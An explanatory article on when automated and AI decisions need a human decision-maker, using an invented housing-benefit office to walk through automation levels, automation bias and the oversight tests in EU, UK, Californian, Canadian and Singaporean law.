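# Which AI decisions can be fully automated and which need a human decision-maker

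## What it means for a person to hold a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions or to recommend them to people, who then decide. Some of this software applies fixed rules, but much of the newer software is artificial intelligence (AI), which draws conclusions from patterns in past data. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists benefit claims, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit among the uses of such software. These decisions are consequential, meaning that each materially affects a person's rights, safety, health, liberty or livelihood.

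Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a person somewhere in the process. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement. Bills for particular sectors have since added more such requirements, a trend the Social Science Research Council traces into 2026.

Anyone designing an AI decision system needs to know which decisions the software can make alone, which need a person, and what that person must be able to do. Saying that "a human is in the loop" doesn't specify any of this. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase for any individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. They deliberately include people who have no real influence on the outcome, because the law often puts people in that position. Decision authority is a more demanding idea. It means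 the power to settle an outcome, with the information, time and standing to settle it differently from the machine.

Suppose a housing-benefit office receives 10,000 claims a month, its AI system recommends refusing 3,000 of them, and a caseworker must sign every refusal. The office can truthfully report that a human is in the loop, but this doesn't tell us whether the caseworker or the software is deciding who gets help with the rent.

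### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms usually describe a person's place in an automated decision. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person decides or approves it. For example, an email program may draft a reply but not send it until the user presses "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a driver uses cruise control and keeps a foot near the brake. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in the individual case. Crootof and colleagues describe a hiring process like this, where software scans each applicant's résumé and video interview and rejects those who miss its criteria, and no one looks at the rejections.

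Writers do not use these terms consistently. Crootof and colleagues count some people "on" the loop as "in" it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add a fourth term, "human in command", for arrangements where people keep ultimate authority over the system. They recommend on-the-loop supervision only where risk is low. A contract or policy that relies on one of these phrases should therefore state what happens before an output takes effect and who can stop it.

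Whether a person is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, the elevator has been fully automatic since the operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger still does most of the deciding. Both descriptions are accurate, and an organisation can usually find a description of its own system that includes a person in the loop.

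### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

In engineering psychology, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work more finely, into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each stage separately and to a different degree. In the invented benefit office, the range might look like this:

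| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A caseworker requests bank statements and reads them | Software collects the records and displays only the entries it has flagged |
| Analysing | Software adds up the deposits that a caseworker has marked as income | Software classifies every deposit and produces one income figure |
| Choosing | Software lists the outcomes that the rules allow | Software selects "refuse" |
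| Acting | A caseworker writes and sends the letter | Software sends the letter and closes the claim |

Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-point scale for the choosing stage, developed from earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without reference to anyone. Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes the person from in the loop to on the loop, so the computer now acts instead of waiting when the person is busy or asleep.

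For research purposes, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, combines stage and level into a single "degree of automation", which rises with later stages and with higher levels within a stage. A designer needs to know which stages are automated, and a single number doesn't show that. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex industrial systems, agree with critics that models based on stages and levels may describe real operators' behaviour poorly. That is a good reason not to use the model to predict how well people will perform, but it is still a sound way to list which tasks fall to the person and which to the machine.

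The list matters most when software does the second stage, analysis, and a person does the third, choosing. In one of the 3,000 recommended refusals (an invented case, like the office), the claimant's sister lent her money for a deposit on a flat, in three instalments. The software classifies the instalments as wages, which puts the claimant's calculated income above the legal limit. The caseworker's screen shows the income figure, the limit and the word "refuse". A conscientious caseworker who applies the rule correctly will refuse the claim, so the software's misclassification determines the outcome even though a person makes the choice. The error is in the analysis, and the caseworker can't detect it from the income figure alone.

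The EDPS notes that a system has often decided a series of intermediate steps before it makes a recommendation, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under that influence. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police in England began using in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that they lacked authority, since they would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Being able to recognise a wrong score and act on it would show that they had authority. As a cautious default, the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and build safeguards accordingly.

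### The jobs a person can do

Even if the office fixes the screen so that caseworkers can see every deposit and change its classification, it still has to decide what it wants caseworkers to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process, and argue that lawmakers rarely state which one they have in mind. Four matter most in consequential decisions: correcting the machine, justifying the outcome, taking responsibility, and stopping the system when it fails. Correction is better treated as two jobs, catching errors and judging exceptions, which makes five jobs that require different powers.

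The most familiar reason to give a person the decision is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. The difference suggests that review helped, though the two groups of cases may not have been alike. Nearly half the reviewed accusations were still false, so adding a reviewer (someone who checks individual outputs) was not enough. To correct errors, a reviewer needs the underlying evidence and the power to override the machine's output, that is, to replace or cancel it.

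Judging exceptions is a different skill. It means recognizing when an output that is right for most people may be wrong for this one. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available if needed. The estimate doesn't hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and rechecking the arithmetic will not reveal why. The physician has to know something about the patient that the software never received. In the benefit office, a reviewer who sees only the file can catch a wrong sum but will miss unusual circumstances that the file leaves out. Judging exceptions there requires contact with claimants and some legal discretion to depart from the usual result.

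A person may also be there to justify the outcome, so that someone refused housing benefit learns why and can contest the refusal. This person must understand how the system reached its result but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, does not strictly need the power to change it. An employee can therefore explain decisions without holding any of them. If the employee cannot see how the system works, the explanation is invented afterwards. That may be worse for the claimant than being told the reason is unknown, because it can lead them to appeal against the wrong reason.

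Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly be held responsible for a decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it, which is close to the definition of decision authority. Without these, the person becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for an outcome they could not control. Elish's related term "moral crumple zone" describes an operator who protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame. US road-safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. Crootof and colleagues suspect that the handover may have been meant to shift blame. The timing does not prove that motive, but it left drivers too little time to use the control they got back.

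Stopping the system is more the job of an operator, who supervises it as it runs, than of a reviewer. If refusals in the benefit office jump after a software update, each file may still look normal, so someone has to watch the totals and have permission to suspend the whole process before finding out what went wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they watch performance over many cases and redesign or retrain the system. The distinction helps with staffing, because a caseworker with forty files is unlikely to notice a trend, and a data analyst who notices one may know nothing about housing law.

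The remaining reasons on Crootof and colleagues' list include showing respect to the person affected, slowing a process down, preserving jobs, and demonstrating that somebody has done something about the risk. Some of these conflict with accuracy, and people can give one reason while acting on another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs, for example, have an incentive to argue that only they can catch the machine's mistakes. They may be right, but if errors are the real concern, better software is also a solution, and an organisation that has not admitted it wants to preserve jobs will find that option hard to discuss. A law or design document should state the purpose of human involvement before it specifies who will be involved.

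### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Crootof and colleagues argue that the strengths of people and machines do not simply add up, because a person working with a machine behaves differently from a person working alone. They call the obvious plan, giving people the jobs they do well and machines the rest, the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at, machines are better at". Two effects account for much of the problem.

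Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer's agreement rate does not show whether they have it, because someone who checks properly may still agree with the system 99 times in a hundred, and someone who disagrees often may still check too little on the cases that matter. The EDPS links the bias to trust in the system's apparent expertise, which is strongest where the calculation is hard or the data specialised and the reviewer feels unqualified to object. Recommendations can also narrow the options a person considers. Experienced professionals are affected too. In an experiment the EDPS cites, radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A caseworker in the benefit office can therefore have every document on the screen and full power to override the system, and still approve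 the refusal of the woman whose sister lent her the money.

The second effect concerns the work that automation leaves for people. Bainbridge (1983), a British psychologist writing about industrial control systems, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought about how to support them. Two tasks typically remain, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is difficult because it requires skills that fade without use. Automating the easy parts of the work also "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult" (Bainbridge, quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). Monitoring is difficult because operators must check the work of a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called these paradoxes the ironies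 of automation. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found them still present in case studies from three fields, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

A benefit claim can usually wait a day, so a caseworker with time and access to the records can recheck the system's work, which a control-room operator facing a fast-moving process cannot do. The problem of lost practice applies more directly to office work. If the invented office lets its software pay the other 7,000 claims by itself, the caseworkers will see mostly claims with contested income, unusual households or missing papers, and no longer the ordinary claims from which they once learned what is normal. A later commentary on Bainbridge, *Ironies of automation* (2020), adds that many present-day systems were automated from the start. Caseworkers in an office like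 that would never have had this practice.

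## Finding where the decision is actually made

In the invented benefit office, a caseworker signs a refusal near the end of a six-step process, though the signature looks like the point of decision. Software checks that the claim is complete, matches the claimant's declared income against bank and tax records, and gives the claim a fraud score, which may raise a flag. Approval and refusal come next. The last step, recovering overpayments, may come months later, when the office finds that it has paid someone too much.

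To find out who decides, a designer can ask the same things about every step: who or what settles the result, what the person involved sees, and what happens if nobody acts. For the invented office, the answers might be:

| Step | Who or what settles it | What a person sees | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Software, using a fixed list of documents | Nobody looks | The claim waits, unpaid, until the missing document arrives |
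| Income matching | Software, which classifies deposits and adds them up | A caseworker later sees one income figure | The figure stands |
| Fraud flag | Software, which holds payment above a set score | An investigator sees the score | The hold continues |
| Approval | Software, for the 7,000 claims it does not recommend refusing | Nobody looks | The software pays once no hold remains |
| Refusal | A caseworker, for the 3,000 claims the software recommends refusing | The income figure, the limit and the word "refuse" | The claim waits, unpaid |
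| Recovery of overpayments | Software, which sets the debt and the monthly deduction | A caseworker sees the case only if the claimant complains | Deductions begin |

The last column is often the most useful because the answer doesn't depend on how carefully people say they work. Recovery goes ahead unless someone stops it, so the software makes that decision even if a manager can cancel any deduction. At the refusal step, nothing final happens without a caseworker. But a claimant with rent due can lose their home while the claim waits, and they have no refusal letter to appeal against.

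The table also shows how an error at one step affects later ones. If the software misses a second job during income matching, it approves the claim without human review, and the mistake shows up months later as a debt. An office that has people review only refusals doesn't check approvals like this one.

### How a flag or a ranking settles a case

When a claimant's fraud score passes the cut-off, the software holds the payment without an official deciding to suspend that claimant. Someone chose the cut-off, perhaps a year earlier, without seeing any of the people it would affect. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or opportunity into an eligibility threshold.

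Investigators then work through the held claims, probably starting with the highest scores. If they can't finish the queue, a claimant near the bottom stays unpaid because the software scored the claim as less suspicious than others. The flag can also affect the review. A caseworker who knows a claim was flagged may read three instalments from the claimant's sister as hidden wages.

A ranking can decide cases without delaying the process. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of a recruitment tool that screens 500 CVs overnight and presents a manager with the ten highest-scoring candidates. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview. The other 490 applicants lose their chance without anyone reading their CVs, whatever the manager decides about the ten. A designer therefore has to trace what happens to the people the system filters out as well as those who reach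 a human decision-maker.

### The legal test in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Ropes & Gray, an organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

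Read literally, "solely" would exempt any process that ends with a person. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

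The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it. Under the ruling, the legal decision is made at the step that settles the outcome, even when a person in another company acts later.

The reach of this reasoning is less clear. The benefit office's income figure looks similar to SCHUFA's score, because a caseworker who sees little else will draw on it strongly. But SCHUFA passed its score to a separate company, so the Court did not have to consider a figure that one organisation both calculates and uses. The Court also did not say how much reliance is "strong", so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten can't tell from the judgment whether its reliance qualifies.

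The EU is considering a change to Article 22 but has not adopted one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of the conditions that permit them, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A position paper from the Czech industry confederation SPCR (2026) supports the rewrite, arguing that legal ambiguity puts both compliance and innovation at risk. The digital rights network EDRi opposes it. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) warns that the proposal could make automated decisions easier to justify whenever a contract is involved, and welcomes the proposal's deletion from the first compromise text in the Council, where member governments negotiate.

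The Council later brought back a narrower change. Its April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. Under the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company could rely on the contract exemption even if a human could have made the same decision. That would matter to a lender but make little difference to a public benefit office, which acts under a statute rather than a contract.

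Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

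### "No meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Meaningful human involvement requires a person to weigh the case and be able to change its outcome, not merely confirm it. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

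The Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions. An organisation may now take most significant decisions automatically, provided that it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. A housing-benefit claim can easily reveal a disability, so the office could not assume that the more permissive rule covers all its cases.

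The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that for human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) to be meaningful, a suitably trained person should review the decision, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The review must cover every individual and happen before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some cases unreviewed. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work before any real case arrives.

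The draft treats a simple rule differently from an evaluation. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made that decision itself, and its software merely applies it. A lettings platform whose software assesses a person's rental history and behaviour, then blocks the lease, has automated the decision. Applied to the benefit office, the distinction gives some unexpected results:

- The completeness check probably isn't a decision at all, because people wrote the list of documents in advance. It can still leave someone unpaid for weeks.
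- The fraud hold probably is one. The ICO's own examples include a bank account frozen on suspicion of fraud, which it says can be a significant decision.
- The 7,000 automatic approvals count as well, since the draft lists approving a benefit, as well as refusing it, among decisions with legal effect. Those claimants also need a way to contest the result, for instance if the amount is too low.
- The 3,000 refusals depend on what caseworkers do before they sign.

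These criteria may still change. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Under the Act, ministers can also change the test itself by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether there is meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

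### California's "replace or substantially replace"

California's privacy regulator approved rules in July 2025 whose scope depends first on the technology used. They cover computer tools that process personal data and replace or "substantially replace" human decisions (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*). Businesses that use these tools for significant decisions, including those on jobs, housing, credit and healthcare, must comply by 1 January 2027. Because the rules bind only businesses, they would cover a company that screens tenants but not a public benefit office.

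In practice, "substantially replace" comes close to the British test, because the rules apply where a business relies on a tool's output without human involvement. The wording suggests a question of degree, which would make it broader than "solely". To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it, and must have the authority to change the decision.

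California gives more weight than the ICO to human review after a decision, a difference that matters most to people who never appeal. Consumers in California can normally opt out of automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the result. Under the ICO's draft, a later appeal is a safeguard, but the original decision still counts as automated.

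### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO has compared how employers described their hiring tools with how they used them. Its report draws on contact with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of those employers believed their tools only supported decisions. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains that they pointed out that hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually chose who would go forward. But the evidence indicated that, in practice, the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

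In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores but, pressed for time, reads the green candidates closely, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button each time. A green candidate in the same competition may get a properly human decision. Human involvement can therefore vary from case to case, and a single label for the whole process can be wrong for the people the process harms.

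A sample of about 30 employers can't show how common this is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters, and the figure is self-reported. The ICO's finding concerns who made the decisions, not whether they were correct, and neither source shows how many of the rejected candidates deserved an interview.

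The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards. If the benefit office took the second option, it would tell claimants that software had refused them and let them contest the decision with a person. Some claimants might be better off with that than with a refusal signed by a caseworker who had looked at only one number. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for recruitment tools that it classes as high-risk.

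### The Durham risk tool

The rejected "red" candidates are a fairly clear case. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the EDPS uses to illustrate quasi-automation, is harder to classify. A moderate score could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a Durham programme that offered rehabilitation in place of prosecution, so the difference between "moderate" and "high" had serious consequences. But the score had no effect until the custody officer acted, and unlike the hiring manager, the officer had the suspect in the building and a police file to read.

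The officers' frequent agreement with the tool doesn't establish whether they or the tool made the decisions. Ropes & Gray distinguish "AI-assisted" decisions, where a reviewer exercises independent judgment, from "AI-shaped" ones, where the human is only nominally part of the process. To tell which kind Durham had, an investigator would need to know what the officers read before they decided, and in what order.

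The legal answer would also depend on which agency used the tool. The 2025 Act applies the "meaningful human involvement" test to the police, but only for decisions with adverse effects. It applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that test, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have overruled HART but never looked beyond the score.

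### Token humans and the charge of "humanwashing"

Rules that apply only when no person is involved give organisations a reason to add one. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. They argue that the phrase reassures the public without describing what the person does, and helps organisations avoid scrutiny. Someone whose case falls outside the GDPR's protection because a human took part may learn very little about what that human did. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies in government create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

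They also object to the word "loop". An engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine, whereas keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A fraud investigator in the benefit office who receives a daily list of held claims but cannot release a payment is in the loop only in the sense of being informed.

Organisations have a legal incentive to pretend that a human makes the decision, though its strength varies. In the EU, a nominal reviewer can appear to lift a prohibition. In the UK, since February 2026, the same reviewer usually spares the organisation only the safeguards, so pretending gains it less. *Humanwashing* is an argument about language and incentives, and it does not count how many organisations pretend. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with seem to have believed their own description, but that belief was convenient for them, and few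 employers would tell a regulator that their reviewers were nominal.

The best reply to the charge is that involvement can be tested. The outcome in SCHUFA depended on how lenders used the score, and the ICO looked beyond the hiring managers' training to what they did. Ropes & Gray therefore advise employers to audit daily practice, including who reviews the output and what discretion they use, instead of perfecting the documentation. In the benefit office, an auditor could check whether caseworkers opened the bank statements before signing, and whether they did so as often for flagged claims as for others. In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved, which would make such checks possible. A refused claimant cannot see those records and receives the same letter whether or not a caseworker was really involved, so the test protects claimants only if a regulator,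 a court or the office itself carries it out.

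## Grading decisions by their consequences

Whether a person should make a decision depends largely on what a wrong answer would do to someone and whether anyone could correct it afterwards. Governments have tried to turn this judgment into rules. Canada's federal government uses a points system, the EU lists specific uses of AI, Singapore's privacy regulator weighs the severity of harm against its probability, and the US government applies a single threshold to its agencies. Each method leaves out something that matters to the benefit office.

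### What makes a wrong decision serious

Grading should start with severity. If the office wrongly refused the woman whose sister lent her money, she could lose her flat, while a claimant whose parents can cover the rent might only have a few anxious weeks. The office doesn't know in advance which claimants have such help, so it should set the grade by what a refusal does to people who have none.

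Reversibility can be hard to judge. The office can pay arrears after a successful appeal, but it can't undo an eviction, so a refusal is reversible only for as long as the landlord will wait. Even an easily reversed effect can last a long time. An official could delete a mistaken fraud marker in a second, yet it may stay on a claimant's record for years because nobody knows it is wrong. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for federal departments, pairs reversibility with duration. Effects at its lowest level are often reversible and brief, while those at its highest are often irreversible and perpetual.

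A right of appeal should lower the grade only if people can use it in time. To contest a decision, a claimant has to know that it was made, understand the reason for it and get an answer before the harm is done. There may therefore be few appeals because there were few errors or because claimants gave up.

The number of people affected matters more for software than for a single official, because software repeats its errors. A tired caseworker misreads some files that a colleague would have read correctly, but software that classifies a family loan as wages will tend to do so in every similar claim. If one in a hundred of the office's 3,000 monthly refusals rested on this mistake (an invented rate), it would affect 30 households a month, or 360 a year, even though a reviewer looking at any one file would probably think an error unlikely. Winning an appeal helps one household but leaves the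 fault in place for the rest. Once someone finds a repeated error, however, the office can correct it everywhere, provided that it kept the records needed to reopen old claims.

Averaging these factors doesn't work well. Evicting someone by mistake isn't acceptable just because few people are affected, and a trivial error can become serious when it reaches a hundred thousand accounts. A designer should treat a very bad answer on one factor as a reason to raise the grade, even if the others are reassuring.

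### Canada's points system

Canada's directive has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that assist a decision as well as those that make one, so an official's final signature doesn't take a system outside the rules. The directive applies to estimating the probability of fraud, matching data from several sources and recommending that an officer deny a benefit, but not to checking that an applicant has filled in the mandatory fields. If the invented office were a Canadian federal department, probably only its completeness check would fall outside the directive.

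A department must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before launching a system. The current version of this questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating and the groups it serves | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
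| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The department converts its total into a percentage, which gives the impact level. Level I runs up to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 upwards. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning the steps the department has taken to control the risks. They deal with consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The department deducts 15 percent from its risk score if it earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

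The level determines whether a person must decide. Under the 2023 text, systems could make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), which set out the wording proposed the previous November, kept this division between Levels II and III. It added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system at the two lower levels. The current questionnaire instructions still list the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

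The weighting is odd for a scheme that determines whether a person has to make the decision. Data can contribute 55 points, slightly more than impact. A system that scored the maximum for the type of decision and its impact, and nothing elsewhere, would get 60 points, or 36 percent, which is Level II, where no person has to decide. Such a system is unlikely to exist, because seriously harmful decisions usually involve sensitive data and vulnerable people, which add points. But because the total measures the riskiness of a whole project, a low score for data can partly offset a high score for severe harm to the people the data describes.

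Uncertainty also lowers the grade, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. An office that has never checked how long wrongly refused claimants go without rent money would therefore score lower than one that has checked and found that they wait a long time. Assuming the worst until someone checks would be safer and would give the department a reason to check.

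### When good safeguards remove the human decision

Suppose the benefit office's system scores 95 of the 169 risk points (the scores in this example are invented). That is 56 percent, which puts it at Level III, so a caseworker must make the final decision. The office then earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5 percent, which is just enough for the deduction. This lowers the risk score by 15 percent to 80.75 points, or 48 percent of the total. The system is now at Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at Level III and the requirement would still apply.

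Any raw score between about 86 and 99 points can cross the line in this way. It's quite likely that some will, because a department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. A project might begin at Level III, add audit trails and an appeal process that lower its score, and reach Level II just before the system handles real claims. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat specifies that putting the required measures in place doesn't change a project's level without a new assessment, but the assessment before launch is compulsory.

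Claimants would keep some protections. Peer review by outside experts applies at Level II and above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the November 2024 wording, a refused claimant at Level II would still receive a specific explanation, and staff could override the system. An assistant deputy minister would approve running the system, instead of the department's most senior civil servant.

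There is a reasonable argument for the deduction. Safeguards can make errors rarer or easier to correct, and a score that ignored them would give departments less reason to invest in them. The threshold is also fairly demanding. A caseworker's signature doesn't protect claimants if the caseworker approves whatever appears on the screen, so well-tested software with a fast appeal process might serve claimants better.

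For refusals of housing benefit, the argument against seems stronger. The mitigation score adds together measures that protect people from different things. Good privacy controls stop a claimant's bank records from leaking, but they don't help if the software misreads those records. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so an office could consult nobody and still score 87 percent. Above all, mitigation can make wrongful refusals less frequent without making each one less severe, and the ones that remain are those for which a human decision might be useful.

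A better rule would let mitigation reduce administrative requirements, such as the seniority of the approving official, but use the unadjusted score to decide whether a person must make the final decision. The benefit office, with an unadjusted score of 56 percent, would then keep caseworkers making the final decisions. It would have good reason to reconsider if a trial showed that caseworkers caught almost no errors, but a high score for paperwork and privacy doesn't show that.

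### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by purpose. It prohibits some practices, sets detailed requirements for a "high-risk" class, requires transparency for certain other systems, and places few duties on most of the rest. One way for a system to qualify as high-risk is to have a use on an exhaustive list covering eight areas, including employment, policing, and access to essential public services.

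The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) explain how to apply the list, which includes housing benefits. A public authority's system is high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate eligibility for these benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, even if the provider requires someone to review the output. The European Commission reasons that a person in the process doesn't change what the system is for. A nominal reviewer therefore helps an organisation less here than under Article 22 of the GDPR.

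There are exemptions, for systems that do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepare for an assessment without evaluating the case

A system can't use any of these exemptions if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation or reliability. In European Commission examples that closely match the benefit office, software that flags incomplete forms for staff to return may be exempt. Fraud-flagging software is high-risk even when a human case handler takes over, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The office couldn't avoid this by buying six separate programs, because the draft treats components as one system when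 their joint outputs materially influence a decision. The completeness check would keep its exemption only if it were genuinely separable from the rest.

Automatic approvals are high-risk too. According to the draft, an authority that makes a grant based on a mistaken evaluation may later reclaim the money, which harms the recipient.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. A benefit office that launches a system in November 2027 could have almost three years before it must comply. Duball, in *European Commission delivers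 draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, links the guidelines' late arrival to the postponement. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026.

The list is easier to apply than a points system, and harder to game, but it has no grades within the high-risk class. A refusal that leads to eviction falls into the same class as a small error in a heating allowance. The boundaries can also look arbitrary to a household. For example, the draft excludes tax remission because it isn't a benefit as such, even though it may support the same people. High-risk status also doesn't generally mean that a person must make each decision. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a design that lets people oversee and override the system.

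### Singapore's two factors and the US threshold

*Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), offers businesses a simpler method, in which human involvement rises with the severity and probability of harm. The scale runs from a human out of the loop, through a supervising human, as with satellite navigation, to a human in the loop, as in medical diagnosis.

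The worked example is an online shop that recommends food products. The shop could automate fully, because a bad recommendation is not a serious problem when the customer can ignore it. This is sensible, but the two factors don't mention that the harm is low because the customer makes the last decision. A benefit claimant can't ignore a refusal. The guide's short version also omits duration and the number of people affected.

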